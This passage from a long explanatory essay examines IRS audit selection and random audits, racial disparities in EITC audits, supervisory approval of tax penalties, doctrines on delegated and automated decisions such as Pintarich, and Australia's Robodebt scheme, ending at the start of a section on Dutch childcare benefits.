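|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | $3,610 | $3,421 | $3,921 |
| 5 | $3,238 | $4,320 | $6,038 |
| 10 | $2,480 | $5,610 | $6,601 |
| 15 | $2,936 | $7,426 | $8,615 |

In classes C and D, which together had almost 16,000 returns, the average assessment more than doubled from the lowest score band to the fifteenth. In class A, returns with higher scores did not yield more tax. TIGTA had good reason to ask why the formula worked so much better in some classes than in others, but the results do not show that the score is useless.

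The IRS says it audits mostly the top 2 to 3% of each class, so even the lowest band in this test consists of high-scoring returns. The results therefore cannot show how well the score separates those returns from the rest. The IRS raised the same objection and said that the random audits supported its formulas. TIGTA replied that the IRS had derived the formulas from those same random audits, and that results from ordinary audits would provide a further check.

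The two sides were also measuring different things. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) describes the IRS's traditional selection tool as a classifier that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported, while TIGTA counted dollars. A classifier can reasonably rank a near-certain $2,000 error above a possible $50,000 one.

The IRS refused to investigate further. It had already updated the formulas for 10 of the 11 classes, and argued that the findings contained nothing it could act on in the current formulas.

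There is much less evidence about newer methods. In June 2026, the IRS announced that advanced analytics allow it to identify high-risk areas "with greater accuracy and efficiency", but gave no figures to support this. TIGTA (2025) has planned a review of how the IRS will conduct audits with fewer employees and "enhanced technology". Any AI model that selects returns will need random audits for training and testing as much as the DIF formulas do, but the IRS has been doing fewer of them.

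### Was the random sample random?

The IRS drew 11,581 returns for its random audits of tax year 2017 and 10,954 for 2019, then cut each sample to 4,000 because it was short of auditors. That leaves an average of about 45 returns in each of the 88 groups. Even if all 45 returns in a group were correct, the group's error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

In July 2022, a news report questioned whether the IRS had chosen these taxpayers at random. The IRS commissioner and members of Congress asked for an inquiry, and TIGTA published the results as *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). The report found nothing wrong with the original samples. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. A contractor who had not worked on the original selection reran the programs with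 the original seeds for the first months of each season and got exactly the same returns.

The contractor also found a programming error that had gone unnoticed since 2010. The program kept jumping back to an earlier place in the list of random numbers instead of continuing to the next unused one. TIGTA still considered the selection random, but the program had missed some returns that it would have picked under the official plan.

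The cut to 4,000 was harder to defend, because officials had not recorded the new seeds before using them. Someone who wanted to keep a particular taxpayer in the 2019 sample could have tried one seed after another until that person stayed in. Because about 37% of the sample survived the cut, this would have taken roughly three attempts on average. TIGTA found no misconduct, but said it would look further into how officials had picked the seeds. IRS research officials suggested that they could choose and record future seeds in front of outsiders. This would take almost no effort, and it would have prevented the doubts about the earlier seeds.

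### Why most people pay anyway

Four thousand random audits a year are too few to frighten anyone. Even the ordinary audit rate seems far too low to deter a calculating taxpayer. Suppose a gardener can hide $1,000 of tax by leaving out some cash jobs. He has a 0.5% chance of an audit, which is more than most people face, and if the auditor catches him he must pay the $1,000 plus a 20% penalty. His expected cost is

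0.005 × ($1,000 + $200) = $6.

He would keep $1,000 for an expected cost of $6. Under the deterrence condition, cheating would stop paying only if he stood to lose more than $200,000. The 75% penalty for proven fraud raises his expected cost only to $8.75. Auditors usually also check related returns, including those for earlier and later years, so he may have more at stake, but not close to 200 times more.

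If the $1,000 is instead tax on wages, his employer has already reported those wages, so the IRS's computer is almost certain to find the gap. With the same penalty, his expected cost is close to $1,200, and he is better off paying.

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested this difference on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Half of them, chosen at random, got a thorough audit, and the other half got none. The next year, people picked at random from both halves received letters threatening an audit. Because audits and letters were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute differences in the later returns to enforcement rather than to differences between the people.

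The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but a substantial amount on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall. Both the audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year. Neither affected third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to deter. Higher tax rates also encouraged evasion, but this effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance.

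Kleven and colleagues examined whether people who don't cheat on their taxes are unwilling or unable to. For wages and bank interest, the results suggest that they are unable to. A standard model of self-interested taxpayers can explain all the findings once it distinguishes between income reported by third parties and income reported only by the taxpayer. A wage earner can therefore have a more accurate return than a shopkeeper without being any more honest.

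The audits counted only the evasion that auditors found, so the true amount on self-reported income was probably higher. Third-party reporting also fails if an employer and a worker agree on cash wages and neither reports them, because the tax office then has no report to compare with the worker's return. But where independent reports exist, a tax office can check every return against them with little effort and save its auditors for income that no third party reports.

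### Why Black taxpayers faced more audits

The IRS does not ask taxpayers about their race, but Elzayn and colleagues estimate that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. For tax year 2014, the audit rate was 0.54% overall, and it was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others.

The research team included one IRS employee and one Treasury employee, and had access to about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Such estimates are often wrong for individuals, so the team calculated a range for the disparity instead of a single figure. They tested the assumptions behind that range on a smaller group whose self-reported race appeared in other government records.

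Much of the disparity came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers paid through the tax system. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. Even among claimants, it audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. Black claimants had not underreported more tax, and they still faced more audits than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

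The main cause was the goal the IRS set for its selection formula. Suppose a building contractor hides so much of his income that he appears poor enough to qualify for the EITC. He underpays by $8,000, of which $3,000 is credit he should not have received. A cleaner claims a $4,000 credit for a nephew who does not legally qualify. A formula that ranks returns by total underpaid tax will put the contractor first, but one that ranks them only by wrongly claimed credits will put the cleaner first. The IRS used the second kind of formula for its main EITC audit programme.

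Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate choosing whom to audit under each goal. Black claimants faced more audits than others when the simulation targeted wrongly claimed credits, and fewer when it targeted total underpaid tax. The claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules on claiming children. The choice of goal did not fully explain the real disparity, which was larger than the difference in wrongly claimed credits would justify. The researchers suspect that some of the data behind the predictions, such as records used to judge who has custody of a child, may be a less accurate guide for some groups than for others.

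Switching goals would uncover more unpaid tax per audit, but each audit would cost more. The IRS can question a claim for a child by letter, and it generally refuses the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. Low-income families may struggle to understand the letter or find the right documents, so a refused claim isn't always false. Finding hidden business income usually takes an examiner with more training. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* reports that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 25 to 40% of the examiners who audit people in person, but only 15% of those who work by mail. An office short of skilled staff has a practical reason to prefer cheaper audits, even if they recover less money.

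In September 2023, the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told the Senate that the agency would substantially reduce mail audits of EITC claims. Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 in fiscal 2023 to 58,000 in fiscal 2024, while audits of everyone else fell, according to Taxgirl. Audits of both groups fell in 2025. Auditing fewer EITC claimants should narrow the overall disparity, but the disparity among claimants depends on which of them the formula selects. The IRS keeps the formula's details confidential to stop people gaming the system. Researchers needed inside access to measure the disparity, and outsiders would need the same access to find out whether it has gone.

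## What an official's signature must mean: tax penalties and delegated decisions

An IRS auditor who finds that someone has underpaid can often add a penalty, commonly 20% of the missing tax. Under section 6751(b) of the US tax code, the IRS cannot charge most penalties unless the auditor's immediate supervisor, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" the decision to impose them. "Personally" seems to mean that the supervisor must think about the case herself. Courts have argued for a decade about when she has to approve, but have shown little interest in whether she reads the file first.

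### Why Congress wanted a second opinion

Congress added the requirement in 1998 after hearing that auditors used penalties as threats. Suppose a café owner deducts the cost of a renovation, and an auditor tells her she can't. She has a decent argument, but he warns her that he will add a penalty unless she stops disputing the tax. The Senate Finance Committee wrote in *Senate Report 105-174* that the IRS should impose penalties only where appropriate and "not as a bargaining chip". The auditor's threat is much weaker if a supervisor can block an unjustified penalty.

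It is hard to say how often auditors did this. A tax lawyer speaking for the American Bar Association told the Senate that it happened often. When the Treasury Department issued new regulations in December 2024, the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), it replied that none of its critics had given a specific example and that no court had ever found an IRS employee bargaining with a penalty. The lack of court findings proves little, though, because a taxpayer who gives in to a threat has no reason to go to court, as the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in *Chai v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017).

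### Penalties that no person decides

Congress exempted some routine penalties from supervisor approval, such as those for filing or paying late, along with any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". The second exemption covers much of the IRS's computer matching. When the computer finds income missing from a return, it generates a notice proposing more tax and a penalty, and the taxpayer has 30 days to respond. If she doesn't dispute it, even because she mislaid the letter, the IRS can charge the penalty without any employee having considered it. A supervisor has to approve the penalty if she disputes it and an employee considers her reply.

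The IRS imposes penalties electronically in the "significant majority of cases", according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests.

A person's decision to impose a tax penalty needs a second person's approval, but a computer's does not. The apparent reason, according to TaxProf Blog's *Lesson From The Tax Court* (2023), is that when a computer decides, no human has discretion over the individual taxpayer to abuse. That makes sense if the only danger is that officials will offer to drop penalties in return for settlements, which a matching program does not do. But a supervisor can also catch people's honest mistakes, and the program makes mistakes too. A payer may have reported the wrong amount, or the taxpayer may have a good excuse that is not in the data.

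The exemption can even cover penalties that depend on a person's intentions. In 2023 the U.S. Tax Court applied it to a penalty for "intentional disregard" of the duty to file wage statements, according to Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023). A computer that detects a missing form can't easily determine why the employer failed to send it.

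One critic of the Treasury rules pointed out that the IRS could keep a penalty "automatic" by ignoring the taxpayer's reply. Treasury answered that IRS policy is to consider such replies fully. It added that if nobody considered a reply, no individual would have made the decision, so there would be no supervisor to approve it. This follows from the wording of the law, but it leaves taxpayers with less protection when the IRS fails to consider their replies.

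### How late can the supervisor approve?

A disputed penalty usually goes through several steps. The auditor proposes it, and the IRS sends a letter giving the taxpayer 30 days to appeal within the agency. If the taxpayer still disagrees, the IRS issues a notice of deficiency, which lets the taxpayer go to the Tax Court before paying. The last step is assessment, when the IRS records the debt and can start to collect it.

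Congress required a supervisor to approve the "initial determination of such assessment" but set no deadline. In 2016 a majority of the U.S. Tax Court held that the supervisor could approve a penalty at any time before it was assessed, even after the court had ruled on it. Five dissenting judges called this reading "implausible in the extreme".

The Second Circuit sided with the dissenters in *Chai*. The judges reasoned that a supervisor's approval matters only while she can still refuse, and she can't refuse once the Tax Court's ruling on a penalty is final, because the IRS must then assess whatever the court upheld. They required approval by the date of the notice of deficiency and made the IRS prove it as part of its case. The IRS had not proved approval, so Chai escaped his penalty even though he had not paid income tax on $2 million.

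In 2020 the Tax Court set an earlier deadline. It held that the IRS needs approval before it formally notifies the taxpayer of a definite decision to impose penalties, as Tax Notes' *Penalty Approval Not Required Before Proposed Adjustments Letter* reported. This often means before the 30-day letter. An earlier deadline fits the law's purpose better, since an auditor can threaten a penalty long before the notice of deficiency. But the Ninth Circuit rejected the Tax Court's deadline in 2022, and the Tenth and Eleventh Circuits did the same within a year, mainly because they could not find it in the statute's text.

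| Source of the rule | Latest time for approval |
|---|---|
| Tax Court majority, 2016 | Before assessment |
| Second Circuit, 2017 | When the IRS issues the notice of deficiency |
| Tax Court, 2020 | Before the first formal letter announcing a definite decision |
| Ninth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits, 2022–23 | Before assessment, or before the supervisor loses the power to refuse, if that is earlier |
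| Treasury rules, 2024 | When the IRS mails the notice of deficiency; before assessment if there is no such notice |

Treasury's rules set a separate deadline for penalties that the IRS first raises in court. In *Swift v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld penalties against a doctor although no supervisor had approved them before the IRS wrote to tell him he owed them. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval* (2026).

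One of Treasury's examples shows that a late approval can do little to stop auditors from bargaining with penalties. An auditor sends a taxpayer a report that includes a penalty, and the taxpayer signs to accept it. The supervisor approves the penalty only after that, and Treasury counts the approval as valid. If the auditor had used a threat to get the signature, the threat would have worked before the supervisor had to review the penalty. Treasury argues that an earlier deadline would not stop bargaining either, and that extra formalities would help people avoid penalties they deserve. *Chai* supports the second point.

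The rules also widen the choice of approvers. An "immediate supervisor" is anyone whose job includes directly reviewing the auditor's penalty proposals, so one auditor can have several. Treasury says this reflects how audit teams work. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* (2025) objected that the definition maximises the number of people who can approve a penalty. In December 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*, which would require approval before the IRS sends the taxpayer anything in writing about a penalty. The bill then went to the Senate Finance Committee.

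### Reading the file or just signing

Treasury rules require little proof of approval. "No signature or particular words are required" as long as the writer evidently meant to approve. A supervisor can approve by signing a cover memo that forwards the file to the appeals office, and courts have accepted an actual rubber stamp. She can also suggest the penalty herself. In another of Treasury's examples, a supervisor emails an auditor to add a second penalty "if the math checks out". He checks and adds it, so legally he proposed it. If she then approves it, the IRS has met the requirement for two people, even though she is reviewing her own idea.

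In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court considered how carefully a supervisor must review a penalty. The company had claimed a loss of $651.2 million. The IRS rejected it and imposed a penalty of about $45.6 million. The auditor had sent his draft to his acting manager on March 22, 2017, and the manager signed it the same day. The company accepted that the manager had approved the penalty in time, on four documents over two months, but argued that he did not "meaningfully review" it. The company said he had not considered whether it had a reasonable basis for claiming the loss and had disclosed the facts, which can be a defence.

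The paperwork suggests how he might have missed this. One question on a worksheet was whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms to its return. It had attached a different form, so the auditor correctly answered no. Under the instructions, he then skipped the next question, which was whether the company had a reasonable basis. The manager signed the finished worksheet.

The court ruled for the IRS, holding that timely written approval satisfied section 6751(b). It said the general law requiring agencies to give reasoned decisions did not apply, because the Tax Court itself determines whether the taxpayer owes the penalty. Even if that law did apply, the court said, the file showed enough reasoning. The manager had met the company's representatives, taken notes on their argument, and approved the penalty again afterwards. The court's main holding, however, would seem to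 protect even a supervisor who signed without reading anything.

Taxpayers have also tried to question supervisors. In cases from 2018 and 2022, the Tax Court refused to let them, reasoning that cross-examination would be "immaterial and wholly irrelevant" once the record contained written approval.

With so little questioning, we can learn almost nothing from court cases about how common rubber-stamping is. Signing off on a $45.6 million penalty in a day is not necessarily hasty, since a manager who has followed an audit for months may need only an hour with the draft. The share of penalties that supervisors refuse would not settle it either, because a supervisor who approves 99 out of 100 may be careless or may simply have careful auditors. To tell the difference, the IRS would have to re-examine a random sample of approved penalties and count how many she should have stopped.

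The time of each approval would be an easier clue to collect. A supervisor who approves thirty penalties in ten minutes has not read thirty files. Some commenters asked Treasury to require digital signatures with automatic timestamps. Treasury agreed that these might be good practice but declined to make them compulsory, because the law requires only written approval.

### "The one who decides must hear"

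American courts had faced a similar question long before section 6751(b). In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum fees for agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents had a legal right to a full hearing, and they complained that Wallace had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this, if true, would deny them a full hearing, because "the one who decides must hear". Wallace had to consider the evidence before deciding, but his staff could take it, sift it and summarise it for him.

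The case went back for trial, where Wallace testified that he had dipped into the huge record, taken the agents' written arguments home to read, and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. In 1938 the Supreme Court declined to examine how much he had read. It struck down the order because the agents had never had a proper chance to answer the government's case against them.

The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after lawyers had again questioned Wallace at length about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. This time the Court said he should never have had to answer such questions, any more than a judge should. Later rulings allow exceptions, such as when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

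Under these two rules, an official must consider the evidence, but the people his decision affects usually can't ask him whether he did. The Court had practical reasons for limiting such questions. If every losing party could cross-examine the official, senior officials would spend much of their time defending old decisions instead of making new ones. But the limit also means that a busy official who signs whatever his staff give him is unlikely to have to admit it.

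Courts therefore rely on documents. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American administrative law has increasingly substituted "procedural proxies for substantive review". Written reasons are a better proxy than a bare signature because a judge can compare them with the file, and may notice that they ignore the main argument or describe the wrong case.

### Acting in the minister's name

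British courts took a different approach to ministers who have no time to read everything. During the Second World War, an official at the Ministry of Works requisitioned a factory belonging to a food company, Carltona. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many duties to perform them all personally. When an official acts under a minister's authority, the official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The minister must also answer for giving an important case to someone too junior to handle it.

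Under this arrangement, the official who knows the case decides it, and no one has to pretend that the minister has read the file. The minister is accountable for both the choice of official and the result. That accountability is weak for ordinary decisions, because Parliament can question a minister about a scandal but has no time to examine thousands of routine cases. People affected by those decisions have to rely on the courts or on complaints within the department.

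Some decisions are too serious to delegate. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Northern Irish politician, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, as the law allowed, but the Court held that the Secretary of State had to make the decision personally, and there was no evidence that he had.

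### The letter nobody had read

In an Australian case, the lack of a decision helped the government. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The official who handled the request had authority to decide it in the name of the Deputy Commissioner, a senior tax official, but he mistakenly believed that someone above him had to decide on so large a sum. He spoke to Pintarich by phone and noted that the tax should be paid while the office considered the interest.

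He then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, and it went out without the official reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. This would have reduced the debt by about A$318,000. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later said it had made a mistake, and in 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

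Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not decide again. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority accepted that the letter could naturally be read to mean that the lump sum would settle everything. But they held that a decision generally needs both a conclusion reached by a mental process and an outward act that makes it final. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision. They conceded that this might seem unfair to Pintarich, but thought such mix-ups would be rare.

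The majority had a reasonable concern. Australian law allows the tax office to cancel interest only if it is satisfied that certain conditions apply, and nobody had considered whether they did. If the letter were binding, a badly worded template could cost the public money that no official had meant to give up.

Justice Duncan Kerr, who dissented, thought an official could make a decision that differed from the one he intended. He compared the case to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. That official has still made a decision. Kerr would ask whether the act was part of the agency's normal work, and whether the outside world would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, however official it looked, because tax is not his business. But the official in this case had authority, had received Pintarich's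 request, and had produced the letter in the course of his job.

Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Agencies were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and some of these systems involved a human only if somebody asked for a review. A test that depends on finding a mental process works badly when a person may not have made the decision.

Kerr's argument is stronger on reliance than on whether the office should have lost all the interest. Neither Pintarich nor the bank could know what the official was thinking. Under the majority's test, an agency can disown a letter by proving that its official paid too little attention to it, so its defence is stronger if he read less. Kerr's test would still have left legal ways to correct or set aside a mistaken decision, but the tax office chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision it was entitled to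 replace. Pintarich tried to add claims based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, but all three judges held that he had raised them too late.

The older doctrines help only partly. *Carltona* settles whose decision the letter would be, since the official was acting in his superior's name, but not whether he made one. Under the 1936 *Morgan* rule, a decision by someone who had not considered the request would be defective, but that doesn't show that no decision was made. The 1941 rule would keep Pintarich's lawyers from probing the official's mind, but here the tax office relied on what he had been thinking. If courts judge an office by its documents when its officials have read too little, they have a good reason to do the same when the documents favour the taxpayer.

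In both countries, the tax office currently benefits when no person has made the decision. The American office can impose such a penalty without approval, and the Australian office did not have to keep its promise.

Australia's High Court refused to hear Pintarich's appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success. On the blog of The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, one commentator wrote that fine legal points about whether anyone had made a decision were of almost no help in running a modern tax system. The journal article *‘It is a bad look’* takes its title from a senior tax office official's comment on the office's treatment of Pintarich.

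Legislators can specify in advance that a computer program's decision counts as the agency's own. Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act as an example. Under such a law, an agency can't escape a computer's decision by showing that none of its staff had thought about it.

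## Automated debt notices in Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian Taxation Office disowned its letter to Joseph Pintarich because no official had made the decision in it. In the same years, Australia's welfare agency defended hundreds of thousands of debts that a computer had calculated and, in most cases, no official had checked. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. Over much the same period, the benefits arm of the Dutch tax authority drove thousands of families into debt over small faults in their childcare claims. In each country, officials applied a bad rule to many people and kept applying it for years after their own lawyers had warned them.

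### Spreading a year's pay over 26 fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who loses her job in June can get help in June, whatever she earned in March. But employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole tax year. To compare this pay with fortnightly earnings, Robodebt divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period.

Suppose a casual waitress earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims no benefits. Then the restaurant lets her go. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, correctly reports that, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without saying when she worked. The program divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she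 earns above A$100. The program then calculates that each fortnight she should have received

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

She received A$450 more than that on 13 occasions, so the program calculates a debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435. In fact she owes nothing, and both she and her employer reported accurately.

Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay hardly varies, but many people on benefits do irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the public inquiry into Robodebt, wrote on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The IRS avoids this problem in its computer matching by comparing a yearly figure from the employer with a yearly figure on the tax return. The Australian program had equally good data but used it to work out fortnightly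 income, which yearly figures cannot show.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to look at the file. Each year, staff picked the roughly 20,000 cases with the largest mismatches and the most likely overpayments. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the mismatch, required the employer to say exactly what it had paid and when.

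A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, described what replaced this in its 2023 report, quoted at length in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from just three past tax years. From September 2016 it sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases its staff used to review in a year. The expected savings depended on staff not handling most of the cases.

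Recipients now had to do the checking. The department wrote to them, telling them to explain the gap online, and if they failed to, the program averaged their pay and raised a debt. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the program would then average it. Others had to account for jobs they had left as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

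Many former recipients had moved and never saw a letter. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would decide most cases by averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

### The government's defence

By then newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining the averaging error. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed.

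The department had matched data and averaged income before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average reflected her actual earnings. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister, still describes averaging as a longstanding practice.

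A government lawyer made a better argument in 2017, advising that the department could average income "as a last resort" when a person had been given the chance to provide details and had not done so. A benefits office cannot wait forever for people who refuse to answer, and some recipients had been overpaid. But failing to answer a letter is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, especially if the letter went to an old address. Averaging was also not the last resort, because the department could still ask the employer. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this advice.

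The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017 that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report in answer to critics. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled him. They first gave him the 2017 advice without the earlier advice that contradicted it. When he pressed for the earlier advice, they falsely told him that the department had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns.

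### Who advised and who signed

That earlier advice dated from late 2014, before the scheme began. A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law, and its lawyers were concerned that averaging might not fit legislation based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, was advised in a memo that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the memo on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the legal changes.

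Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

Almost everyone involved could say someone else was responsible. Human Services had designed the scheme, but Social Services was responsible for the law. Morrison told the inquiry that he set the direction and expected the public service to deliver. The rest of the Cabinet relied on his proposal, later ministers relied on the Ombudsman, and the Ombudsman relied on the departments. Each sign-off made it seem that somebody had checked whether the scheme was legal.

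The Royal Commission held that Morrison should have asked why a legal warning had vanished within weeks, and that he "chose not to inquire". This is close to Dennis Thompson's standard that ignorance does not excuse an official who had good reason to expect a problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog, later cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. It found that he failed to realise the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments, according to the broadcaster SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The two findings are compatible, because a minister can neglect to ask a question without being corrupt.

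Legal advice could also go unused because it was left as a draft. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that the law did not allow averaging of this kind. The department never had it finalised and did not act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

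### Winning one case at a time

People who received a debt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Several tribunal members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the debts of the people who had won but continued to average everyone else's income.

If the department thought these rulings were wrong, its own arrangements required it to refer them to Social Services, which could consider appealing to the tribunal's higher level. An appeal might have settled the question for everybody. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a person with a new debt had no easy way to learn that others had already successfully challenged an identical one.

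Mark Lemley defends quick patent examination on the assumption that a court will correct the mistakes that matter. When an American court finds a patent invalid, the owner generally cannot enforce it against anyone else. A successful Robodebt appeal, by contrast, cancelled one debt and left the rule in place. People also had to understand the calculation before they could appeal, and the notices did not explain it.

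In 2019 a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court. The department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, rather than defending averaging and getting a ruling. Government lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled a second case, Amato, in which the court declared that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. In November 2019, almost five years after the first internal warning, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

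### Who paid for Robodebt

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). That is an average of almost A$2,000 for each person who paid. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of a further A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, including legal costs.

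The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported the more serious claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, calling the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

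About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who repaid money on an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving harm, unless a later recalculation showed that they owed at least as much as they had paid. People in that position, and people who never paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Relatives can also claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt contributed to someone's death. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to go out by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026).

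The New Daily puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure roughly equals the two settlements plus all the cancelled debts, so it apparently includes money the government had no right to claim. In 2015 ministers expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Few individuals suffered serious consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) investigated 16 current and former officials and found that 12 of them had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only the four who were still public servants faced sanctions, ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. They must disclose the findings if they apply for government work, according to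 ACOSS, the welfare council that had warned the minister in 2016.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It opened an investigation after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. The resulting report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither of them to prosecutors, because some of their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

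It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. The Royal Commission had found that Campbell stopped her staff from getting legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. The two inquiries had much the same documents and witnesses but disagreed about what she had done wrong, which suggests that it is hard to judge individuals by their own contribution.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

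Dutch parents who use childcare pay part of the cost and receive a benefit for the rest. The benefits office pays in advance, using the parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount later. Honest mistakes are common under this system.

The office treated small mistakes like large ones. Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards a €12,000 childcare bill and owed the other €2,000 herself. If she could show only €1,700 in payments, the office demanded the entire €10,000 back. Parents who had already spent the money on childcare could face several of these demands at once, one for each year.

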